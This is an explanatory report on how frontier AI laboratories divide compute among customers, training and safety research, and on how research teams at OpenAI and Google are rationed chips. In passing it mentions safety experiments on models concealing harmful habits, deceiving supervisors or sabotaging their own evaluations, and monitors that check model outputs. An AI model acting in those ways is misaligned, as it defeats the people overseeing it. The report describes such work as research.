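# How AI laboratories divide their compute, and what competition for it does to safety research

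## What compute is and what a laboratory uses it for

AI laboratories are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models. They train and run these models on specialised computer chips, whose processing capacity the industry calls compute. A laboratory needs compute to answer its customers' questions, to develop its next model and to study whether its models are safe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its compute among these three uses, and notes that compute used for safety cannot serve customers or advance the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached. Critics and companies argue over how large the safety share is or ought to be, often citing percentages that are hard to interpret without knowing what they include.

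### AI chips and how to count them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. A computer's central processor handles a wide range of general tasks. A GPU, as *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) explains, does many calculations at once. This suits AI models, because training or running one consists mainly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications can be done at the same time. Nvidia designs the most widely used GPUs. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, the TPU and the Trainium.

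The number of chips a laboratory has measures its capacity at one moment, while chip-hours measure its use over time. For example, 1,000 chips running for 30 days make 720,000 chip-hours. Researchers who compare training runs often count the arithmetic operations each run needed, and accountants measure compute by what it costs.

Chips differ in computing power, so a simple count is misleading when a laboratory owns several kinds. The research organisation Epoch AI converts mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on manufacturers' peak figures, but chips in use fall short of their peak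 by varying amounts.

Laboratories rarely disclose which chips they have, so outsiders often estimate their computing power from their electricity capacity. OpenAI published the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) combines these figures with assumptions about the mix of chips to estimate that OpenAI had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. Power roughly tripled while computing power roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more computation per watt. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending and plausible hourly prices, gave a broadly similar result. Epoch AI still calls the figures more tentative than its standard data.

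### Why a laboratory cannot buy more at short notice

A laboratory usually can't rent another 10,000 chips within a week, so its safety research has to compete for chips as well as money. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its planned share sale. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes the company as calling the market for compute “intensely competitive”. Anthropic rents most of its capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also build AI products, and it warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first.

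Laboratories therefore buy early and for long periods. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). One of its contracts with Google runs from April 2026 to July 2033 and requires it to pay at least $114.5 billion whether or not it uses the chips. About 80 percent of Anthropic's planned spending is non-cancellable or must be paid regardless of use, according to an earlier Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The company has to book capacity before it knows how much its customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) points out. If its forecast is too low, every team is short of compute for a year or more.

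Chips also need a building and a power supply. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reports an estimate by the analysts Sightline Climate that 30 to 50 percent of the AI data centres due to open in the United States in 2026 would open late or not at all. The Week's *Data centers* lists the obstacles: too few workers and gas turbines, limits on the electricity grid, slow permits and local opposition. Amazon has kept Nvidia equipment in warehouses because it arrived before the power was ready, as Singh recounts from a Business Insider investigation. After hardware was delivered, the cloud company CoreWeave still needed about three months in early 2025 to bring it into service, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI.

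Over a few weeks or months, a laboratory's compute is close to fixed, though it can get some more by paying extra. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its capacity, and told investors that this usually costs more per unit. In 2026 it also rented a whole data centre, Colossus 1, from Elon Musk's xAI, which gave it about 300,000 H100-equivalents within months. Epoch AI thinks it may have paid a large premium. Such a deal is possible only when a rival has a finished data centre to spare. Prices have also risen across the market. Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of GPUs had increased by about 30 percent by May 2026, and *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported a 48 percent increase for Nvidia chips in the months before April. The contract terms and these prices support the prospectus's description of the risk, although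 prospectuses tend to describe risks at their gravest because investors can sue over a danger that the company left out.

### The competing uses

The public sees the compute that laboratories use to serve customers. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and every question to a chatbot uses a little compute. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, use far more, because one request sets off a series of calls to the model. Free users need the same processing as paying ones and bring in no direct revenue, though some later subscribe. A laboratory that runs short of compute has to slow its service or cap usage. In April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained about hitting their usage limits sooner than expected.

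The laboratory's staff also run its models to write software, analyse results and, increasingly, carry out research. This is inference too, but Tom's Hardware places it under research and development in Anthropic's accounts, along with training. Figures for "inference" and "serving customers" can therefore differ considerably.

A final training run produces the model that the company will release. It occupies a large block of closely connected chips for weeks or months. Developers first train the model to predict text. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Each attempt requires running the model, so a large part of reinforcement learning is inference done during training.

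Before they commit to a final run, researchers test ideas in many smaller experiments, such as a different mixture of data, a change to the model's design, or a new scoring rule. Most of these ideas fail. These experiments and the training of stronger models together make up capability research.

Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm. Gan's definition covers the testing and evaluation of models, as well as alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers chose for it, and interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. In a wider sense, a laboratory's safety work also includes routine checks of models in use. These kinds of work have quite different compute requirements.

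### How three kinds of safety work use compute

Laboratories run research experiments to find better methods. A team might train a model to conceal a harmful habit and then test whether their colleagues' tools can detect it, or record a model's internal activity over millions of sentences and train a second model to sort the recordings. The team can run a smaller experiment, using a small model and a handful of chips, but the result may not hold for a large model. Experiments can also be delayed, and alignment experiments are easy to postpone because nothing breaks on the day a manager does so.

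Evaluation before release means testing a particular model for dangerous behaviour, for example by having it attempt thousands of hacking tasks or giving it chances to deceive its supervisors. It consists almost entirely of inference and comes in bursts when a new model is ready, just when the product teams want chips for the launch. But evaluators have some leverage that experimenters lack, because if the company has committed to testing before release, a shortage of chips for the tests delays the product.

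While a model is in training or in use, a second program, often a smaller model, continuously monitors its outputs and actions and flags or blocks whatever looks dangerous. The extra compute this takes is the monitoring overhead, and it grows with the model's activity. If a monitor needs 4 percent as much compute as the model it checks, a service running on 50,000 chips needs another 2,000 for monitoring, and doubling the service doubles both numbers. A company's total safety compute can therefore rise solely because it has more customers, even though its alignment researchers get no more.

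### Opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative it rules out. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 identical chips. It uses 40,000 to serve paying customers, 10,000 to serve free users, 10,000 for its staff's use of models, 20,000 for a final training run and 15,000 for capability experiments. The remaining 5,000 are available for the next 90 days, and three teams want them.

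The product team could use the 5,000 chips to launch a new service, which the managers expect to earn $60 million. The training team could add them to the final run. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, a run that takes 100 days on 20,000 chips would take 80 days on 25,000, and the managers value the earlier release at $45 million. The safety team wants to use them to test whether its monitoring would catch a model that sabotaged its own evaluation. The test would earn nothing, and no one can predict what it will find.

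Running 5,000 chips for 90 days uses 10.8 million chip-hours, which cost $21.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. An accountant would record that amount as the cost of the safety test. To the managers, the test costs $60 million, because it displaces the launch. (It does not cost $105 million, since the chips could have done only one of the other two jobs.) If the laboratory could immediately rent another 5,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour, it would pay $32.4 million to do both the test and the launch, and the cost of the test would fall to that amount. A shortage of chips on the market makes safety research cost the company more than the rent suggests.

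Using the compute for the launch also means giving up the safety test. But the managers have a dollar figure for the launch and none for the test, and part of the benefit of a safer model goes to people outside the company.

Real laboratories make choices like this. OpenAI scaled back its video generator Sora in early 2026 to move compute to its core services, as Broadband Breakfast reported. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware, and does not disclose how it decides the split. Unlike the chips in the example, real chips are not identical. A large training run needs chips with fast connections between them, and software written for one make of chip may not run on another. Anthropic has built a system that assigns work across four makes of chip, but told investors that this took years of investment. When a safety team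 uses chips that would otherwise be idle at night, however, the teams competing with it for compute lose almost nothing.

### Four questions about a percentage

Suppose the imaginary laboratory gives the 5,000 chips to its safety staff, who use 2,000 for research experiments, 1,000 for evaluation and 2,000 for monitoring. The laboratory could truthfully publish any of the following figures.

| What the company reports | Calculation | Share |
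|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of all the chips it rents | 5,000 of 100,000 | 5% |
| The same, counting 25,000 chips on which a cloud company runs its models | 5,000 of 125,000 | 4% |
| Share of training, experiments and safety work | 5,000 of 40,000 | 12.5% |
| Share of experiments and safety work, without the final training run | 5,000 of 20,000 | 25% |
| Share of the chips it had a year earlier | 5,000 of 25,000 | 20% |
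| Average over the year, if safety has the chips for only 90 days | 5,000 × 90/365, of 100,000 | 1.2% |
| Share for safety research experiments alone | 2,000 of 100,000 | 2% |
| Share that the safety team schedules itself | 1,500 of 100,000 | 1.5% |

Much of the spread comes from the denominator, the total that the share is measured against. People can reasonably disagree about what to include in it. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control but draws some revenue from. Epoch AI estimates that counting these chips would raise OpenAI's compute by around 25 percent, and by at most 50 percent. The share also depends on whether compute is measured in chips or processing power. If the 5,000 safety chips were an older type with half the power of the rest, safety would have 5 percent of the chips but 2.6 percent of the processing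 power.

A team's share of compute depends on the period over which it is measured. The 20 percent in the table assumes that the laboratory quadrupled its chips in a year, which is about how fast OpenAI has grown. If the laboratory keeps growing at that rate, the share of a team that keeps the same 5,000 chips will fall from 5 percent to 1.25 percent in another year. In 2023 OpenAI promised superintelligence safety 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, which was much less than 20 percent of what it would later own. A pledge that runs over several years also leaves open whether the team gets the chips at the start or at the end.

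Safety's share of compute also depends on which work is counted. Someone interested in new alignment methods would count only the 2,000 chips for experiments. A company could instead add the part of its final training run that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. If that part takes a tenth of the run, the safety total grows by another 2,000 chips and its share rises to 7 percent. But this training also makes the product easier to sell, and there is no agreed rule for dividing it between safety and product work. A safety researcher's use of a model to write code is similarly hard to classify, since the accounts may list it as internal use.

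A company's researchers cannot always use the chips it owns. Epoch AI notes that Google rents out a large portion of its compute or gives it to other internal uses, and that Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, has no access to that portion. A team inside a laboratory may also lack control over some of the chips it uses. In the example, the safety staff decide what runs on 1,500 chips, but the other 3,500 are in a shared pool, and the product team may take them back when customer demand rises. The safety staff could not safely start an experiment that needs 3,000 chips for three uninterrupted months.

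## What company accounts and outside estimates show about the split

The large AI laboratories publish little about how they divide their compute. Until recently, outsiders had to estimate the split between research and serving customers from press reports of the companies' spending. In October 2026 they got firmer figures for one laboratory from Anthropic's accounts. They know far less about how much compute goes to safety research. The most direct figure is a share of Anthropic's research compute during one week, so converting it to a share of the company's total compute requires a few assumptions.

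### OpenAI

OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also gives a roughly even split for 2025 and a higher research share for 2024. Both estimates rest on reported figures. The public cannot yet check the estimates against OpenAI's accounts because the company filed for its share sale confidentially.

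Research and development here includes the final training runs. Epoch AI found in earlier work that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to those runs, and it sees the same pattern at other laboratories. A safety team that wanted chips for an experiment was therefore probably competing mostly with other people's experiments.

OpenAI's research compute grew even as research's share of the total fell from three quarters to a half. OpenAI's reported cloud bill was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Applying the two shares to these totals gives about $5.1 billion of research compute in 2024 and $8.2 billion in 2025, a rise of 60 percent. Compute for customers grew much faster, from about $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 900,000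 H100-equivalents for research in 2025, more than twice what the whole company had at the end of 2024.

Spending on research compute is also much smaller than the whole research budget. OpenAI's research and development expenses were $19 billion in 2025, of which only about $8 billion was for compute. A promise to spend a tenth of the research budget on safety would therefore commit more than twice as much money as a promise of a tenth of research compute.

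The OpenAI figures probably leave out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI's high estimate is that this equals a quarter of the compute in OpenAI's own fleet. Counting that much as customer use would lower the research share for 2025 from 50 percent to 40 percent (50 out of 125). One reason to count it was that OpenAI received a fifth of Microsoft's revenue from selling the models, but a renegotiation in April 2026 ended that arrangement, so the case for counting it is now weaker.

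### Anthropic

The compute costs in Anthropic's prospectus include cloud fees, data-centre rent, equipment leases and energy bills, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Accounts like these are better evidence than press reports because a company is legally answerable to investors for their contents.

Tom's Hardware worked out the customers' share by comparing the total compute bill with the cost of revenue, the accounting line for what Anthropic spends on running Claude for paying customers. This gives an upper limit, presumably because the cost of revenue may include things other than compute. For 2025 as a whole, Gan gives an upper limit of 38 percent. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported from a draft of the prospectus that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute that year. Subtracting the first half of 2025 from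 these annual figures gives the approximate figures in the middle column below.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $5.0 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Paying customers' share, at most | 44% | 35% | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $119 million | – | $640 million |
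| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | – | $5.93 billion |

Spending on paying customers more than doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while spending on training, research and internal use grew nearly fivefold. At least 73 percent of the compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share includes free users, who may have taken up to 7 percent of the total, and the staff's everyday use of Claude, so it is larger than the research share, though people sometimes treat the two as the same.

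The accounts allow a rough check on the earlier estimates. Epoch AI had used a press report that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 7 percent less than the figure in the draft prospectus. Epoch AI also estimated that about 60 percent of the 2025 total went to research and development, a figure Gan cites. This fits the accounts, because at least 62 percent went to uses other than serving paying customers, and free users accounted for a few percentage points of that. These matches are some reason to trust the OpenAI figures, which are based on the same kind of reporting.

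### How far the accounts can be trusted on this point

In passages of the filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its shared compute "a single, fungible pool" and says it plans and assesses that compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The company must still have some rule for deciding how much of the spending to record as the cost of serving customers, but it has not disclosed that rule.

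The rule could make a considerable difference. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic records compute as an expense when the capacity becomes available, regardless of demand. Suppose that out of every 100 chips, 27 are serving customers on average and another 10 are held in reserve for the busiest hours. The customers' share is 37 percent if the accountants charge the reserve to customers and 27 percent if they charge it to research, although researchers may get little use out of chips that they have to give back every morning. So the 27 percent is an upper limit only if one accepts Anthropic's way of dividing the cost.

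These are also shares of spending, and a dollar buys more computation on some of Anthropic's chips than on others. If the chips that serve customers cost half as much per unit of computation as the rest, 27 percent of the spending would buy 43 percent of the computation. If they cost more than the rest, the share would be below 27 percent. The published figures don't show which is the case.

The chips may be less interchangeable than the word "fungible" suggests. Gan points to a warning in the same filing that Anthropic could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change. Gan's example is compute built for training that has since ended.

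Gan also concludes that Anthropic values another chip in research more than the revenue the chip would earn from customers. Anthropic told investors that demand for its compute had historically exceeded supply, and that it is "first and foremost a research lab". Gan takes this to mean that it sells less inference than its customers would buy because it wants to keep compute for research. This conclusion seems fair, because managers could have moved more of the shared pool to waiting customers. But research also produces the next model, which customers will pay for, and Gan accepts that the value Anthropic places on research includes staying ahead of its rivals. Much of the apparent preference for research may therefore be ordinary investment in future products, and it is not evidence of a preference for safety research.

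### Comparing the two companies

The share of OpenAI's compute that went to research fell between 2024 and 2025, while the share of Anthropic's compute that went to uses other than serving paying customers rose between 2025 and 2026. The two trends cover different years, and the companies count customer use differently.

One difference is that the half of OpenAI's compute used for inference serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing, while Anthropic's 38 percent for 2025 covers only paying customers. Based on estimates for the first halves of 2025 and 2026, including free users would raise Anthropic's figure by roughly 6 percentage points.

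The other difference is who pays for the compute when cloud companies sell access to the models. OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used in this way. Anthropic pays for the compute behind the Claude models that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell, and counts all the revenue as its own. Epoch AI estimated the amount of this compute in 2025 from the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid those companies as their share of sales. If their share was between 20 and 40 percent, the sales came to roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25 percent of the revenue from running Claude. Since research and training took most of Anthropic's compute, Epoch AI estimated that these sales used about 10 percent of the total.

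These two corrections almost cancel out. Adding 6 points to the customers' share for free users, then removing the 10 points for cloud sales from both that share and the total, gives 34 out of 90, or 38 percent again. By a definition close to OpenAI's, Anthropic therefore used at most about 38 percent of its 2025 compute for customers, compared with about half at OpenAI. The gap is probably real, but both figures are too rough to establish its exact size.

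### Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese laboratories

Google and Meta are harder to study because they use AI chips for many things besides their laboratories' work, so it is unclear even how much compute the laboratories have in total. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025 and that it expected slightly more than half to go there in 2026. Google Cloud's share includes chips that Google rents to other companies, but also much of the business use of Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of models.

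Epoch AI had to guess how much of each half belonged to Google DeepMind. It assumed about 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent of Google's working AI chips overall, with a plausible range of 32 to 67 percent. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though the true number could be between 1 million and 2.5 million.

Alphabet's accounts also list $16.8 billion of spending in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", which the company describes as mainly shared AI research and development, although they also include philanthropy and some legal and personnel costs. Because Google makes its own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin, Epoch AI estimates that an H100-equivalent costs it less than $8,700 a year. If half of the $16.8 billion went on compute, it would have paid for over a million H100-equivalents for research alone,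 which Epoch AI thinks may be too high. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40 percent of all Google's compute went to training at Google DeepMind, which would be nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's count of Google's working chips. These estimates put research at between 60 and 90 percent of Google DeepMind's compute, a range too wide to be very useful.

Meta disclosed in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, including the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users. That spending includes things other than AI, so it doesn't show how much of Meta's AI compute went to its laboratory. Industry analysts suggested in passing on a podcast in mid-2025 that 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs ran the recommendation systems. In Epoch AI's model, the share for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, is between 33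 and 80 percent, a range that Epoch's researchers admit is based partly on impression. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has promised the division "by far the greatest compute per researcher", a statement of ambition that includes no number.

Outsiders can estimate total compute more precisely for SpaceXAI, the laboratory formerly called xAI, because most of its compute is in two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that it had 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 551,000 to 700,000. But this figure combines research, training and inference, as do Epoch AI's totals for the other laboratories.

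At its launch in September 2026, Epoch AI's dataset covered only American developers, so it had no comparable estimates for companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Epoch AI says this is because its researchers know the American industry better, and it would like to cover other laboratories, including the leading Chinese ones.

### Safety's share of Anthropic's research compute

Anthropic has published an estimate that, unlike the figures so far, separates safety research from other work. It estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Gan reports that the estimate relied on best-effort labels, meaning that Anthropic sorted its research computing as well as it could without the kind of records an auditor would want. Gan's own economic model assumes that safety gets 5 percent of all compute.

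Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute depends on how much of the total went to research. If paying customers used the full 27 percent that the accounts allow, and everything else was research, then safety's 6 percent of research compute was about 4.4 percent of the total. Serving free users is not research, however, and subtracting up to 7 points for it lowers research's share to 66 percent and safety's to about 4 percent. Subtracting the staff's ordinary use of Claude would lower safety's share further, by an unknown amount.

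Safety's share could have been higher than 4.4 percent, because the 73 percent is a minimum. If paying customers took only 20 percent of the compute, research could have taken up to 80 percent, and safety's share could have been 4.8 percent. The only firm limit is 6 percent, since research cannot use more than all of the company's compute. That limit applies only to the week in question and to whatever Anthropic labelled as safety. The 4.4 percent figure also combines a share of six months' spending with a share of one week's research compute, which Anthropic may have measured in chip-hours.

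Labelling mistakes can greatly distort a share as small as 6 percent. If 3 percent of the other research were wrongly labelled as safety, it would make up about half of the 6 percent. If half of the real safety work were labelled as something else, the true share would be about 12 percent. Such errors are likely because safety training is hard to separate from product work.

The figure also depends on which week was chosen. Testing before a release would raise it, while a large final training run would lower it by adding to total compute. One week of data is not enough to tell whether 6 percent was normal for the year, or whether the share was rising or falling.

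Safety's share of the total may also leave out some work that doesn't run on research compute. Programs that monitor customers' conversations run alongside the service, so Anthropic may count them as part of the cost of serving customers. If they used 4 percent as much compute as the models they check, as in the earlier example, including them would raise safety's share by about one percentage point.

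The number is Anthropic's own, and no outsider has confirmed it. There is no obvious reason to suspect that Anthropic inflated it, because if the company had mainly wanted to impress people, it could easily have chosen a wider definition and published a larger share. The number is uncertain mainly because the method is rough.

A small share can still amount to a lot of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 4.4 percent, safety research would have had about 52,000 of them, a quarter of what the entire company had a year earlier. This figure indicates only the scale, because it applies the share from one week in 2026 to the end of 2025, and nobody has shown that the share was the same then.

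### Publication counts

Laboratories seldom measure safety compute, so some people look at their publications instead. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication list. The OpenAI posts went back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, but the Google DeepMind list began only in 2023.

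Finke gave the title of each item to a language model, Gemini Flash 3, which estimated the probability that it was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded to one. For each company, Finke fitted a line with a few bends to estimate how the chance that a new publication was about safety changed over the years.

The trends went against the companies' reputations. Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. Finke concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their recent output might rank them equally. But the samples were small, and the companies' 90 percent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the ranking is much less certain than the decline in Anthropic's share.

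Even that fall may partly reflect where Anthropic publishes. Commenters on the cross-posted version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. Finke accepted the point and said that a second version should include those posts. Finke had also suggested that the fall might have happened because teams working on products such as Claude Code had started to publish more.

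A more damaging objection is that laboratories keep most of their capability research secret. One commenter argued that the question is how much of all work on leading language models concerns safety, and that laboratories publish little of that work. Finke had expected successful results to be published after perhaps six months. The commenter replied that laboratories rarely share research that would help improve the most capable models, though many still publish safety work.

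The effect could be large. If a laboratory completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects in a year and publishes 8 of each, safety makes up half of its publications but only a tenth of its projects. If it does the same work the next year but becomes more secretive and publishes only 2 of the capability projects, the safety share of its publications rises to 80 percent. A change of this kind could account for OpenAI's rising share, and differences in secrecy could account for part of any gap between companies.

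Google DeepMind's count, by contrast, makes safety look like a smaller part of its work because, as the same commenter noted, the company publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its language models. Finke also warned against comparing a full list of papers with the posts that other companies choose for their blogs, and thought the Google DeepMind figure was probably closer to how its researchers spend their time.

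Finke acknowledged these weaknesses and suggested weighting each item by its number of authors or another measure of effort. That would make the count a better measure of people's work, but not necessarily of the compute they use. An interpretability paper may need only a few chips, while a post announcing a new model can represent months of training on tens of thousands of them.

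## How compute is rationed among research teams

Research teams at OpenAI and Google have to ask for compute, and there is not enough for everyone who asks. Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from interviews with OpenAI's executives and from current and former staff of the two companies. Anthropic has said it plans its compute as a single pool, but it has not said how it chooses between projects. Even less is public about research teams at Meta and Microsoft.

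### How OpenAI allocates compute

Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a February 2026 Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times that draws on ten current and former employees. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described the executives' side of the process in *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), an interview with the podcast Latent Space. He divides the company's research into three broad areas: pre-training (in which a model learns from large amounts of data), reinforcement learning, and alignment together with post-training (which shapes how a trained model behaves).

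OpenAI includes three to five bets from each organisation in its research roadmap and gives the big bets large blocks of compute. Managers also get flexible pools of compute for projects they believe in, and they have some freedom to adjust the allocations set above them. Chen said the company was trying to be more directive about compute than before.

The executives repeat the exercise regularly. Chen uses each round to ask whether compute and people are going to the most important work. The roadmap changes little, but the resources assigned to each part of it change. His interviewer had heard that OpenAI's leaders go through about 300 projects every one to two months, a figure that Chen neither confirmed nor corrected. Three areas with three to five bets each would make only 9 to 15 bets. If there are 300 projects, most must either belong to one of those bets or depend on a manager's flexible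 pool.

A researcher can get an idea onto the roadmap by producing evidence for it. Chen said that several core parts of the roadmap began with a researcher working without direction. But producing evidence takes compute, and managers may hesitate to use it this way while the current approach is working. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, met this resistance at first. Chen said the work continued because of the conviction of people such as Jakub Pachocki, now chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder. Researchers without such backers depend on a manager willing to allocate part of a flexible pool to an unproven idea.

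OpenAI also ranks its products, and the ranking affects research. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in April 2026 (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*) that its top two products were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that the company would not have enough compute even for those. OpenAI gave up the video generator Sora partly because Sora's models work differently from the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and developing both was too hard with limited compute. It kept image generation, which is popular with users and runs on the GPT architecture, so work on the main models improves it too. Some Sora research continues for robotics. Brockman said that the pain of allocating compute "goes up, not down, over time", although OpenAI's supply has roughly quadrupled each year.

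### The complaints at OpenAI and the company's reply

Several people close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that in the months before February 2026, researchers who didn't work on language models often had their requests for compute refused or got too little to validate their work. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One person said that the company had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year.

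Seniority did not guarantee compute either. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president who had led the work on reasoning, left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him said that the leadership rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing architecture more promising. The leadership might therefore have refused Tworek even if chips had been more plentiful.

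Chen rejected the report's account of the company. He said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. But in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, Epoch AI estimated that research and development of every kind took only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. For foundational research to be the majority, Chen would have to count nearly everything that goes into developing the next language model, or research's share must have risen since. If he is counting that broadly, his statement and the complaints can both be true, because a company can spend most of its compute on research into language models and refuse compute to almost everyone else.

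The staff accounts are good evidence that some teams were short of compute, since several people described the same pattern and the dispute over Tworek's work had witnesses on both sides. They are weaker evidence of how common this was, because researchers who got the chips they wanted have less reason to talk to a reporter. The report also doesn't give the number of requests or the proportion refused. Chen is in a position to know these figures but hasn't published them. Some researchers may also ask for more than they need because they expect a cut.

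### Google's market for chips and what replaced it

Google Brain, one of the two laboratories that merged into Google DeepMind in 2023, let researchers obtain chips without needing an executive or manager to approve their projects. Each researcher received credits to spend in an internal market, where the price of chips rose and fell with demand. Two former researchers, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, described the system in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Colleagues pooled their credits and used each other's when someone was asleep or on holiday. OpenAI researchers also receive credits, but theirs are closer to a grant.

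Models were also smaller then, so a researcher could do useful work with a modest number of chips. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Google concentrated on large language models. Current and former employees said compute became accessible mostly to people on high-priority projects such as Gemini. Google still has a pool for individual researchers, but Dai said supply is tight whenever the company is training a large model.

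A count of refused requests would understate the shortage because it would miss the requests that researchers never make, as Dai's own case shows. In the summer of 2025 he photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. He wanted to work on the problem but quickly concluded that he would not get enough compute at Google, so he left and founded a company, Elorian.

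Another former researcher, Ioannis Antonoglou, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training. He and a colleague believed reinforcement learning was the next frontier, and in 2024 they left to found ReflectionAI. Reinforcement learning has since become a usual part of training, so if he was right, Google underfunded something that proved important. Goldie said Google offered her more compute to stay, which suggests that a researcher's bargaining position can affect how much compute they get, as well as the project itself. She left anyway, and said that at her new company she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

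All three give their names and specific details, which makes their accounts easier to check than anonymous ones. But they run start-ups that compete with Google for staff and investors, so they have an interest in saying that research is easier outside Google. Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for directing compute to its most important priorities, which balances the needs of customers and users against long-term research.

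Google's research teams also compete with the rest of the company for compute. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*, a source told CNBC that Google allocates capacity years in advance among research, products and cloud customers, but that priorities can shift with little notice. Google has been setting up executive councils to balance these uses, according to Hoodline (2026), which summarizes reporting in The Information. Woo and Liu report in *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* that the compute shortage has also forced Google Cloud to turn down outside customers.

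Control over the chips has itself caused conflict. In August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis. Senior people in the cloud division expected the change to ease their tensions with the laboratory over chips, according to a source in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters report. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* infers that Google Cloud's chief executive probably gained more control over allocation. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, has said that leaders make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models. That assurance covers Gemini, and a researcher working on something else can't rely on it.

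### When a launch or a training run needs chips

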